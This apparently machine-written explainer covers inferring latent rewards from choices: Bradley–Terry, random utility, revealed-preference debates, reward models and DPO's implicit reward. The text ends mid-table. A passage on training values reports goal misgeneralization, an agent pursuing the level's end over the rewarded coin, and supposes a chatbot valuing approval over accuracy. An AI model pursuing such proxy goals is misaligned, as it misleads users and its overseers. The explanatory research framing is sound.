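# Inferring an agent's internal reward from the preferences it expresses

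## How a hidden reward is linked to observed choices

A latent-reward preference model is a statistical model of how an agent chooses. It assumes that the agent assigns each option a number, called its latent reward, that outsiders cannot see, and that the agent usually picks the option with the higher number. The agent may be a shopper, a commuter, a person comparing two answers from a chatbot, or the chatbot itself. Economists call the latent reward "utility". In *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Koyejo tells students to read "utility" in these models as "reward" in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score.

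Nobody observes the reward, so inferring it depends on how it is linked to behaviour. The data are comparisons, in each of which a chooser sees two options and picks one. The choice probability is how often the chooser would pick A over B if asked the same question many times. A choice rule is an assumed function from hidden rewards to choice probabilities. The most familiar choice rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which can be written as a one-line formula.

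### Why the same question gets different answers

People who compare the same two options on different occasions do not always choose the same one. If they always picked the better option, their choices would reveal which was better but not by how much. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from this inconsistency, using lifted weights, shades of grey and specimens of handwriting. He concluded that an observer's inner response to a specimen fluctuates around a most common value, and that the observer reports whichever specimen seems better at that moment.

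Inconsistent judgments make it harder to rank specimens cleanly, but they also make it possible to measure how far apart the specimens are in quality. An observer often changes their mind about which of two similar specimens is better, but almost never does so when the difference in quality is large, so the frequency of reversals indicates the size of the gap.

In a random utility model, the chooser values option A at r_A + ε_A on each occasion, where r_A is the option's latent reward and ε_A is random noise, and takes the option with the higher total. For example, a tired reader may value an answer with latent reward 2 at 1.6 and a rival answer with latent reward 1 at 1.9. The reader would then choose the rival, but would choose the first answer in most repeats of the comparison.

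Psychologists and economists disagree about the source of randomness in people's choices. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), written by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences for that year's Nobel prize in economics, contrasts two views. In the psychological view, individual choice is itself probabilistic. The economist Daniel McFadden instead treated each person's choice as deterministic and the randomness as the analyst's ignorance about people and options. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, pointed out that the two views are formally equivalent. One subject who draws a new set of values for every question produces the same percentages as an experimenter who draws a new person, with fixed values, for every question.

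A choice probability of 73% may describe one person who picks A 73% of the time, or a group in which 73% always pick A and the rest always pick B. The difference matters a good deal for inferring a particular agent's reward, though hardly at all for forecasting bus ridership. Koyejo notes that most machine-learning applications pool individuals into one model. Thurstone was also willing to pool judges, as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the specimens.

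### The Bradley–Terry formula

The Bradley–Terry model makes the choice probability depend only on the difference between two latent rewards:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. It equals one half when the difference in reward is zero, so the agent is equally likely to choose either option. As the difference grows, σ approaches 1 without reaching it, so the agent always has some chance of choosing the worse option.

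Suppose a chatbot has produced three answers to a question, and a reader's latent reward is 2 for answer A, 1 for answer B and 0 for answer C.

| Comparison | Reward difference | Odds | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 73% |
| A over C | 2 | 7.39 to 1 | 88% |

The odds are the probability of picking one option divided by the probability of picking the other. Their natural logarithm, the log-odds, equals the reward difference, so odds of 2.72 correspond to a difference of 1 and odds of 7.39 to a difference of 2. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, also give the older form of the model, in which every option has a positive strength π and option A is picked over option B with probability π_A/(π_A + π_B). An option's reward is the logarithm of its strength. Answers A,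 B and C have strengths 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so their rewards are 2, 1 and 0.

Because reward differences add, odds multiply, which restricts the choices an agent can make under this rule. A reader who picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time must pick A over C 88% of the time. If the same reader picked A over C only 73% of the time, no three rewards would reproduce the percentages. In 1955 the statistician I. J. Good argued in the other direction, deriving the rule from the multiplication of odds, and Hamilton and colleagues set out the steps. The derivation starts from the requirement that the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C equal the odds of A over C. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. These sums hold for every trio of options only if each log-odds is a difference between two numbers, one per option, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

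The rule allows cyclic choices. In the example, a reader who makes the three comparisons independently will pick A over B, B over C and then C over A with probability 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6%. The reverse cycle has the same probability. Roughly one reader in eight will therefore produce a cycle even though the underlying rewards are consistently ordered, so a single cycle is weak evidence that a chooser has no latent reward.

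### From percentages back to rewards

An investigator who knows the choice probabilities can calculate the reward differences by inverting the formula: r_A − r_B = log(P/(1 − P)). A choice probability of 73% gives log(0.73/0.27) = 0.99, and 88% gives log(0.88/0.12) = 1.99. Up to rounding, these match the original differences of 1 and 2. Setting C's reward to zero by convention then recovers the original rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

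Observed percentages come from finite samples, so they contain errors, and the reverse formula magnifies those errors near 0% and 100%. Moving from 50% to 51% changes the inferred difference by 0.04, while moving from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.70, about eighteen times as much. If a chooser picks A every time, the formula gives an infinite difference, but this only means that the investigator has not yet seen the chooser pick B. Lopsided comparisons therefore show which option has the higher reward but give a poor estimate of the difference.

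*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) illustrates the inference with real data from a taste test. Tasters compared four variations of a product, two at a time, in 372 comparisons. They preferred variation 2 to variation 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, and never compared variations 3 and 4 with each other. The fitted strengths of variations 1 to 4 were 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. From the last two, the model gives a 62% probability that a taster would prefer variation 3 to variation 4. It can estimate this because tasters had compared both with variations 1 and 2.

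The main practical attraction of assuming a latent reward is that a few numbers can stand in for every possible pairing. Bradley tested the fit and found no reason to doubt the model, but the test was mild. It fitted three free numbers to five observed percentages, which left only two degrees of freedom for detecting a poor fit, and there was no observed percentage to check the 62% against. Bradley also reported that, in his long experience with food and consumer testing, the model usually fits well, and that when it doesn't, one or more of the products often has a characteristic that the others lack.

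### Where the formula came from

Researchers in several fields arrived at the idea separately. Thurstone assumed noise that follows the bell-shaped normal curve, which gives a slightly different choice rule but very similar results in practice. At about the same time, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out what is now called the Bradley–Terry formula to rate chess players. The Elo ratings still used in chess are closely related to it.

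According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, the economist introduced "revealed preference" in 1938 to tell, from a consumer's choices alone, whether a change in prices had left the consumer better off. His theory made no allowance for noise in those choices. A shopper who takes one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first, and a later reversal counts against the theory, whereas Thurstone would have treated it as a measurement.

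Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered Zermelo's formula in 1952, and it is now named after them. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it from a general principle of choice in 1959. In a 1974 paper, McFadden combined the psychologists' mathematics with the economists' assumption that consumers maximise utility. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, he assumed that each person maximises utility exactly and treated the part of utility that the analyst cannot see as random. If the unseen parts are independent of one another and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve, the choice probabilities take the logistic form. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

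### Luce's axiom and the second bus

Luce's choice axiom requires that the probability of choosing an option from a small set equal its probability in a larger set containing it, divided by the total probability that the larger set gives to the members of the small one. Equivalently, the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. It follows that each option has a fixed strength and is chosen in proportion to that strength, provided that no option is certain to be chosen over another, a condition stated in *Probabilities of Choices Among Very Similar Objects* (Becker and DeGroot, 1974).

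In the running example, a reader who sees all three answers at once should pick A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. If C is removed, the ratio of A to B stays at 67 to 24, so the reader should pick A 73% of the time, as before.

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to the formula in 1960 with an example about music. Someone chooses between a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's Eighth Symphony, and is then also offered a second recording of the Eighth under a different conductor. The better-known version of the example uses buses. In *Nested logit models*, Bierlaire describes a traveller choosing between a car and a bus that take equally long, so each has probability 1/2. If half the buses are red and half are blue, and the two colours are listed as separate options, the formula gives each of the three options 1/3, so the car's share drops from 1/2 to 1/3. But the colour of the buses should not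 affect whether people drive, so the car should keep its half and the two buses should split the rest.

The error comes from assuming that the noise is independent across options. Whatever makes a traveller favour the blue bus on a given morning also makes them favour the red one, so the noise terms for the two buses are correlated. McFadden gives an equivalent example with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. Every two-way choice in his example is an even split, so Bradley–Terry fits those choices perfectly with three equal rewards. The error appears only in the three-way choice, so an investigator who collects only pairwise choices would never see it.

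Choices between pairs can also be inconsistent with any single set of rewards. For example, people might choose between a pony and two bicycles that are identical except that one has a slightly better bell. Almost everyone who compares the bicycles picks the one with the better bell, but the bell persuades hardly anyone who prefers the pony, so each bicycle still splits choices about evenly with the pony. If choice probabilities depend only on differences in reward, the even splits imply that the bicycles have equal rewards, which contradicts the large difference implied by the near-unanimous choice between them. Two chatbot answers that are identical except for one typo are like the two bicycles.

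### Reward models, and AI models as choosers

Developers of language models use the formula to turn human judgments into a training signal. They show many people prompts, each with two candidate answers, and record which answer each person prefers. Then they train a neural network, the reward model, which assigns one number to a prompt and answer together. For each recorded comparison, the training procedure computes σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), the probability of the person's choice given the network's current numbers, and adjusts the network to reduce the penalty −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the two answers have equal numbers, the penalty is 0.69; if the preferred answer leads by 2, it is 0.13. The taste test had a separate number for each product, whereas a reward model has to produce numbers for answers that nobody has compared, which it can do only by learning which features of a text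 people tend to prefer. The developers then train the language model itself to write answers that get high numbers. Hamilton and colleagues list language models among the formula's many uses, especially since work in 2023 by Rafailov and colleagues, who applied it to the language model directly and dropped the separate reward model.

Researchers have also begun to study the choices of AI models this way. They repeatedly ask a model to pick between two tasks or two states of the world, then fit latent rewards to its picks with the same formula or a similar one. This use is more ambitious because the fitted rewards are supposed to describe something about the AI model itself, whereas a reward model can be useful as a summary of what human raters tend to like.

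### What the formula leaves open

It is unclear whether any such number exists in the chooser, and good predictions do not settle the question. In the early 1970s, McFadden surveyed commuters around San Francisco and forecast that the BART rail system, which had not yet opened, would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. But he acknowledged in Access Magazine that his team was partly right for the wrong reasons, since it had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep taking the bus. Thurstone called his scale "at best an artificial construct" and did not claim that it existed in the observer's head. His companion paper *Three Psychophysical Laws* adds that, without an outside measure of the quality being judged, no judgment counts as correct, and the percentages show only how often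 judgments agree.

Even if the hidden reward exists, choices may not be enough to determine it. Rewards of 12, 11 and 10 for the three answers would produce the same percentages as rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and this is the most harmless of the ambiguities. Econometricians use the term identification for the general problem of whether data can separate the true model from other models that would generate the same observations. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes identification as the defining challenge of econometrics and contrasts it with an engineering tradition that typically takes the objective as given and asks how to pursue it. Anyone who infers a reward from choices faces the identification problem because the objective is unknown.

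## Deciding what the inferred reward stands for

When a reader picks answer A over answer C in 88% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A's latent reward 2 above C's. An investigator who reports that number might mean any of three things. The 2 may be shorthand for the 88%, with no claim about what goes on in the reader's head. It may describe something inside the reader that causes the picks, such as the strength of a desire. Or it may mean that A is better for the reader, or that the reader would judge it better after thinking it through.

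Comparisons alone can support using the reward as shorthand for the choices, provided that it also predicts choices the investigator did not use to fit it. A causal claim requires evidence that something in the chooser tracks the reward, and that changing that something would change the choices. A claim about what is good for the chooser requires either a measure of the good that is independent of the choices or evidence of what the chooser would decide with better information and more time. Economists and philosophers have argued over these interpretations since the 1930s.

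### A summary of choices

Samuelson took the most austere view in his 1938 work on revealed preference, where he proposed to define preference by choice and so start anew by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how the research he began ended up giving economists better tools for deriving utility functions from choices, including Sydney Afriat's 1967 method for constructing one from a finite set of observations. According to the encyclopedia, most economists never followed Samuelson in doing without mental states, and he may later have changed his mind.

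A researcher can work only with choices, because they are the only data available, and still believe that real desires produce them. Beck separates this policy about evidence from the stronger doctrine that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice, which is the one philosophers dispute.

Its best-known recent defender is the philosopher Johanna Thoma, whose *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021) starts from the variety of human motives. People choose out of habit, impulse, obligation or careful calculation, and psychologists broadly agree that the same person chooses in different ways in different circumstances. Researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. If the choices are consistent enough, a preference ranking can describe all of these agents without any theory of what moves them.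 This view is attractive for studying chatbots because researchers can fit rewards to a chatbot's choices without first settling whether it has desires.

Critics reply that one cannot infer preferences from choices without knowing what the chooser believes. In an example that Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict Sam's next meal badly. Similarly, a rater who picks a chatbot's answer for its impressive references, not knowing that the chatbot invented them, has not shown a preference for invented references.

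Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of this criticism. She allows beliefs into the description of the options, so that Sam chose "what looks like avocado cream", but still treats preference as a matter of choice. According to Beck, she proposes that the description include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change what the agent chooses. Beck objects that these are exactly the features the agent cares about, so the proposal reintroduces motives under another name. This objection has some force against revealed preference theory as a doctrine, but less against the practice of inferring preferences from choices, because an investigator can find out which features matter by varying them and watching the choices, without first having a theory of motives.

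Another objection is that equating preference with choice makes explanations circular. If preferring the vegetarian dish just is choosing it, then "she chose it because she prefers it" means "she chose it because she chose it". Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that a preference can explain a choice without mentioning causes, by showing how the choice fits with many others. The economist Ian Little made a similar point in 1949, in a passage that Thoma quotes, when he compared a preference ranking to a map of England, which is based only on the terrain but still explains it.

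Much successful work needs the inferred reward only to predict choices. McFadden's forecast of rail ridership depended on how commuters would choose, and it would have been just as accurate if nothing in their heads resembled a utility. The same is true of a reward model that developers use only to predict which answers raters will like.

### A cause inside the chooser

Most philosophers of economics think preferences are mental states. Daniel Hausman, whom Thoma treats as representative, defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, meaning that an agent prefers A to B if it evaluates A as better after considering everything relevant. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, treat preferences like electrons, which physicists cannot see but infer from observable effects. On this view, an inferred reward can fit every choice observed so far and still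 be wrong, because it is a claim about the agent's mental states rather than about those choices.

Thoma's main argument against the mental reading starts with an example from her own breakfast. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. A model with one reward for coffee and one for tea would have to treat her as indifferent or as having changed her mind. Neither is true, because on each day she would have chosen the same drink even if her flatmate had mislaid it and she had to look for it. To get consistent preferences, the modeller has to describe the options in much more detail, specifying whether she has a meeting that day, how much milk there is, whether she is running late, and so on.

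Thoma doubts that people have attitudes towards outcomes described in such detail. She likes the taste of coffee and wants to keep her nerves down before meetings, and those two broad attitudes explain both mornings. In her view, the modeller constructs the detailed ranking. If she is right, the number attached to a whole option is not itself a mental state, though it depends on real attitudes. A reader comparing chatbot answers would then have attitudes to accuracy, length and tone, but perhaps none that corresponds to the single reward of answer A.

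Beck replies that a preference could be the whole mechanism that leads someone to choose coffee on ordinary days and tea on meeting days, and need not be a conscious attitude. This is a version of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever it consists of. A functionalist can therefore claim that the mechanism exists while knowing no more than Thoma about its details. By the same standard, a chatbot could have preferences if some part of it played the right causal role.

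Beck imagines an observer who sees Thoma only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would summarise those choices perfectly, but it would be a false description of the mechanism, which also responds to meetings. The example is a good objection to someone who counts only actual choices, but a weaker one to Thoma, who also counts what an agent would choose and could therefore call the function false too. Choice probabilities are also hypothetical, because they concern what a chooser would do if asked many times. The practical difference between the two sides is perhaps smaller than it seems, because both have reason to observe the chooser in new conditions before trusting the reward.

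Changing the conditions can expose a cause unrelated to the options as the investigator describes them. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe someone who receives the files of two job candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and picks A because that file is on top, ignoring the contents. An observer wrongly concludes that A seemed the better candidate. Swapping the files would reveal the mistake, and the same check is useful for any rater or chatbot that might favour whichever answer comes first. Rubinstein and Salant argue that economists should treat the order of a list as part of the data when they can observe it.

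Choices can have a perfectly orderly cause that doesn't assign one number to each option. Rubinstein and Salant also discuss a traveller who first rules out any hotel that another beats on both stars and price, then uses a more complicated rule to choose among the rest. Suppose hotel B beats hotel C on both, and that in the second step the traveller favours A over B and C over A. Then the traveller always picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The noisy readers of the running example also produced occasional cycles, but this one is systematic, and no set of latent rewards will reproduce it. Rubinstein and Salant show how to work out both steps from a full record of the choices, but an investigator who assumed a single reward would be looking for the wrong thing.

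Evidence that the inferred reward is an internal cause therefore has to go beyond a good fit to the expressed preferences. Beck mentions verbal reports, psychological experiments and brain measurements as sources of such evidence about people. With language models, researchers can also read and alter the internal computations directly.

### What is good for the chooser

In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist Amartya Sen criticised economists for expecting a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests and welfare, summarise their idea of what should be done, and describe their actual choices (the passage is reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions could be perfectly consistent but "must be a bit of a fool".

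The argument depends on distinguishing three motives, which Peter and Schmid (2005) list in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* as narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Sen calls it sympathy when the thought of a stranger's suffering makes someone miserable, so that helping the stranger also relieves the helper. A person who helps out of commitment does so because it is right, even if it leaves them worse off. Either motive may lead to the same donation, so an investigator who sees only the donation cannot tell whether it left the donor better off. As a remedy, Sen proposed "rankings of preference rankings", quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), in which a person has several possible orderings and also a view about which of them would be best to have. For example, a meat-eater may wish they preferred vegetables.

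Hausman instead defines a preference as including everything relevant to the choice, so a moral commitment that sways the choice is already part of the preference. One ranking is again enough to account for behaviour, but it no longer measures welfare. Defending the causal reading this way in effect means conceding Sen's point about the good.

Even perfectly consistent choices don't show that the inferred reward measures happiness. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person whose happiness an observer can measure perfectly, and who, through some fault or a bad rule of thumb, always chooses whatever brings the least of it. A preference ranking fits these choices because they are consistent, but it is the reverse of the ranking by happiness. The same problem arises when choices are noisy. If the three answers in the running example would bring a reader happiness of 2, 1 and 0, and the reader chose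 by the Bradley–Terry rule with rewards of −2, −1 and 0, the model would fit just as well as it does for a reader who tends to choose the answers that bring more happiness.

That person is fictional, but psychologists have found milder cases among ordinary people. Daniel Kahneman distinguished decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a choice, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels when it happens. He gave the example of a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. The man never remembers which, so he uses both equally often. A latent-reward model fitted to his choices would assign the two toasters equal reward.

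Kahneman and his colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which is still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, about two-thirds chose the longer one, although it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. Kahneman's explanation was that people choose by memory, which depends heavily on how an episode ends and little on how long it lasts. Whether the choice was a mistake depends on whether total discomfort is the right measure. Someone might reasonably care about having a better memory, though it is hard to believe that many participants had this in mind.

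Kahneman and Sugden (2005) considered basing the economic appraisal of policies on experienced utility. They argue that people forecast their own experience badly because they underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to. A question about one feature of life draws attention to that feature, so asking may distort the answer. They discuss an alternative source of evidence, the "day reconstruction method", in which people recall the previous day episode by episode and report how each one felt. This method also depends on memory, so it has errors too, but they differ from the errors in choices.

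The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found a similar split in animals between what he calls "wanting" and "liking". When he and his colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains that drive motivation, the rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. Yet they still licked their lips as healthy rats do when sugar water touched their tongues. Mice with abnormally high dopamine headed for a sweet reward more quickly and directly than ordinary mice, but their facial reactions to the taste showed no more pleasure. Facial reactions are an imperfect sign of enjoyment, especially in mice. Even so, the results support the causal reading, because they point to a physical quantity that drives pursuit. They also weaken any inference from that quantity to the animal's good, since a latent reward inferred from how hard these animals worked would measure wanting rather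 than liking.

Some theorists look instead to what the chooser would favour on reflection, sometimes called deliberative reward. Researchers can test claims about it by giving the chooser more time and information and seeing whether the choices change. Reflective judgment still differs from a person's welfare, because the person may decide on reflection to sacrifice some of it.

### The reward in training and the values a model acquires

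Reinforcement learning adds another ambiguity, because "reward" there is primarily a training signal. Even in the standard method for training a chatbot on human preferences, the word can refer to several quantities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the human raters' latent reward, the reward model's fitted version of it, and the quantity the chatbot is trained on, which is the fitted reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The penalty is meant to keep the chatbot from producing strange outputs that the reward model cannot judge reliably.

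The trained chatbot does not automatically value any of these. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, and the training program scores it and shifts the model's parameters to make that answer more likely, by an amount proportional to the score. The model does not have to represent or predict the score, and the program usually stops calculating it once training ends. The trained network is left with dispositions that earned high scores during training.

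Many different dispositions could have led a chatbot to receive the same training scores. It might give polite, accurate answers because something in it favours helping people, because something in it favours approval, or because it has picked up many habits with no single aim behind them. If all of these produce the same answers to the training prompts, they receive the same scores, so we cannot use the scores to distinguish them. They might lead to very different answers elsewhere, for example when the accurate answer is one nobody wants to hear.

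In a 2022 experiment on goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the far end of a level in a simple video game. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end anyway. The training reward had been for the coin, but collecting the coin had always coincided with reaching the end, and the agent had learned to go to the end. The experiment shows that someone who knew the training reward exactly could still be wrong about what the agent would pursue. It doesn't show that the agent valued the end of the level, which is again a causal claim, because a habit of moving right may account for the behaviour.

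The training reward is still useful evidence because it makes some dispositions much more likely than others. For example, an agent trained to collect coins will seldom be good at avoiding them. But the reward is evidence about how the agent developed, so investigators have to study the agent itself to learn what it now pursues.

### The implicit reward of a language model

The subtitle of the paper by Rafailov and colleagues, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to a piece of algebra, though it sounds like a discovery about what goes on inside language models. The algebra shows that the existence of a reward can prove little.

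Write π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x. These probabilities together are the model's policy. Write π_ref for the policy of the reference model, the version from which training starts. The standard training method looks for the policy with the highest average value of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

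π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

After substituting this back, the quantity to maximise for each prompt is β log Z(x) minus β times the average of log(π/π_r). That average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is best.

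The three answers from before have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In this example, β is 1 and the reference model gives those answers with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%.

| Answer | Reference model | Reward | Best policy | log(π/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2 | 53% | 0.97 |
| B | 30% | 1 | 29% | −0.03 |
| C | 50% | 0 | 18% | −1.03 |

The last column is the implicit reward. Adding log Z, which is 1.03 here, to each entry gives back 2, 1 and 0. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only that difference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore puts the implicit reward into the formula and adjusts the language model until the formula fits the raters' comparisons. In a test on summarising forum posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written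 ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for the older method.

We can also start with any policy π that has the same support as the reference model, meaning that it gives a positive probability to exactly the same answers. Language models normally satisfy this condition because their output formula gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. If we define the reward as r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) and put it into the formula for the best policy, the exponential undoes the logarithm, π_ref cancels, and each term in Z(x) becomes π(y|x). These terms add up to 1, so Z(x) is 1 and the best policy for this reward is π itself.

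Every such policy is therefore exactly optimal for some reward, however the policy arose. Suppose someone rolls dice to choose the probabilities and gets 10% for A, 60% for B and 30% for C. With the same reference model, these probabilities are the optimal policy for rewards of −0.69, 0.69 and −0.51. A model damaged by adding random numbers to its parameters would also have an implicit reward, and would perfectly maximise that reward minus the penalty.

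This is compatible with the theorem of Rafailov and colleagues, which goes from rewards to policies. It states that for any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, some policy expresses it, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. They wanted to be sure that DPO did not restrict the rewards it could learn. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says of the rearranged formula that the reward "can be recovered from the optimal policy". "Recovered" is accurate if there was a reward at the start and training reached the optimum for it, but the dice had no reward to begin with.

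The implicit reward also depends on which reference model the investigator picks. Comparing the trained policy in the table (53%, 29% and 18%) with a reference model that gives A 70%, B 20% and C 10% changes the implicit rewards to −0.28, 0.38 and 0.58. C now ranks highest and A lowest, although the trained model has not changed. The implicit reward describes how the trained model differs from the reference model. A value that the trained model held should not reverse when the investigator changes the reference model.

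DPO also involves two choosers that are easy to confuse, the raters and the language model. The procedure fits the implicit reward to the raters' choices, so a good fit is evidence about what the raters favour, as recorded by the model. A claim about the model's own preferences needs a test that some models could fail. An investigator could, for instance, ask the model directly which of two answers it prefers and check whether its picks follow the implicit reward, which the algebra does not guarantee.

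## Choosing the rule that turns reward into choice

The size of an inferred reward depends on the choice rule that the investigator assumes. This rule combines two separate assumptions, one about noise (how far and how often the chooser's valuations stray from the latent rewards) and one about the quantity that the chooser compares. For two short chatbot answers, that quantity is most obviously the reward of each answer. But a viewer comparing two clips of a moving car might add up the good and bad things that happen in each clip, or might judge how well the driver did in the circumstances, and the two methods can favour different clips.

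### The shape of the noise

In a random utility model, the chooser picks A when ε_B < ε_A + d, where d is the reward gap r_A − r_B and ε_A and ε_B are noise terms. The probability of picking A depends on the distribution of the noise.

McFadden's independent Gumbel noise leads to the logistic rule in a few steps. A Gumbel variable falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)), and its density at x is e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)). Suppose ε_A takes the value x. Because the noise terms are independent, ε_B falls below x + d with probability exp(−e^(−x−d)). Averaging over all possible values of x gives

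P(A over B) = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)) exp(−e^(−x−d)) dx = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)(1 + e^(−d))) dx

Substituting u = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of exp(−u(1 + e^(−d))) from zero to infinity, which is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), or σ(d).

With Thurstone's normal noise, the difference between the two independent noise terms is also normal, and its variance is the sum of theirs. If each noise term has variance s², the difference has variance 2s², so

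P(A over B) = Φ(d/(s√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the difference has variance 1, the rule is simply Φ(d).

Both rules leave the scale of reward undetermined. Researchers often write the logistic rule as σ(βd), where d is the reward gap and β is the inverse temperature. A higher β means more consistent choices. Doubling β and halving every reward gap leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

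Both rules also imply that a chooser almost never gets an easy comparison wrong. Real people do, because they misread the screen or stop paying attention. A simple remedy is to assume that the chooser flips a coin on a fixed fraction λ of comparisons and follows the logistic rule on the rest:

P(A over B) = λ/2 + (1 − λ)σ(d)

If λ is 10%, half of the coin flips go to the worse option, so the choice probability always stays between 5% and 95%.

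The table gives the reward gap inferred under each rule from the same choice rate, with β = 1 and a variance of 1 for the difference between the normal noise terms.

| A over B | Logistic | Normal | Logistic with 10% coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.13 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 | 2.83 |
| 98% | 3.89 | 2.05 | Impossible |

The gaps of 1.00 and 0.62 differ mainly because the two rules measure reward in different units, so comparing ratios is more informative. Moving from 73.1% to 98% multiplies the gap by 3.9 under the logistic rule and by 3.3 under the normal rule. The normal curve has thinner tails, so a proportionally smaller increase in reward makes the chooser nearly certain.

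It takes a lot of data to tell the rules apart using choices alone. Suppose a reader picks A over B 73.1% of the time and B over C equally often. The reader should then pick A over C 88.1% of the time under the logistic rule, 89.1% under the normal rule, and 86.6% under the logistic rule if 10% of choices are coin flips. Even if the investigator knew the first two rates exactly, reducing the standard error to half a percentage point would take about 4,000 comparisons of A with C, and that is barely enough to separate the logistic rule from the normal one. This is one reason some researchers also record how long people take to answer.

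A high choice rate is better evidence against a given rate of coin flips, but only if it comes from many choices. A chooser whose true rate is 95% has about a 12% chance of picking A at least 98 times in 100.

Allowing for coin flips matters most when someone picks the lower-reward option by mistake. If A's reward exceeds B's by 7, the logistic rule gives a pick of B a probability of 0.09%, and the penalty used in fitting, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 7.0. If 10% of choices are coin flips, the probability is about 5% and the penalty is 3.0. Fitting the plain logistic rule to careless answers will therefore produce reward gaps that are too small, because shrinking the large gaps gives the mistakes a higher probability.

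### What the chooser compares

Developers who train robots or game-playing programs on human judgments often show people two short segments of behaviour and ask which is better. A segment is a series of situations and the actions taken in them, with a reward at each step. Developers usually assume that people compare the segments' partial returns, meaning the sum of the rewards in each segment. The probability that a person prefers the first segment is then σ applied to the difference, the first partial return minus the second.

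Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret instead, meaning how far each segment falls short of the best behaviour available. Let V*(s) be the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from situation s onwards. If chance plays no part,

regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

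The bracket is the reward the agent has already received plus the most it can still earn. Regret is zero when every action was the best one and positive otherwise. The probability of choosing a segment is σ of the other segment's regret minus this segment's regret, so people tend to pick the segment with less regret.

Their example has two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and then heads for the wall, and the clip stops just before a bad crash. In the second, a crash is likely at the start, but the driver ends up with only a scrape. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crash has a reward of −10, a scrape has a reward of −1 and everything else has a reward of 0.

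| Clip | V* at start | Partial return | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

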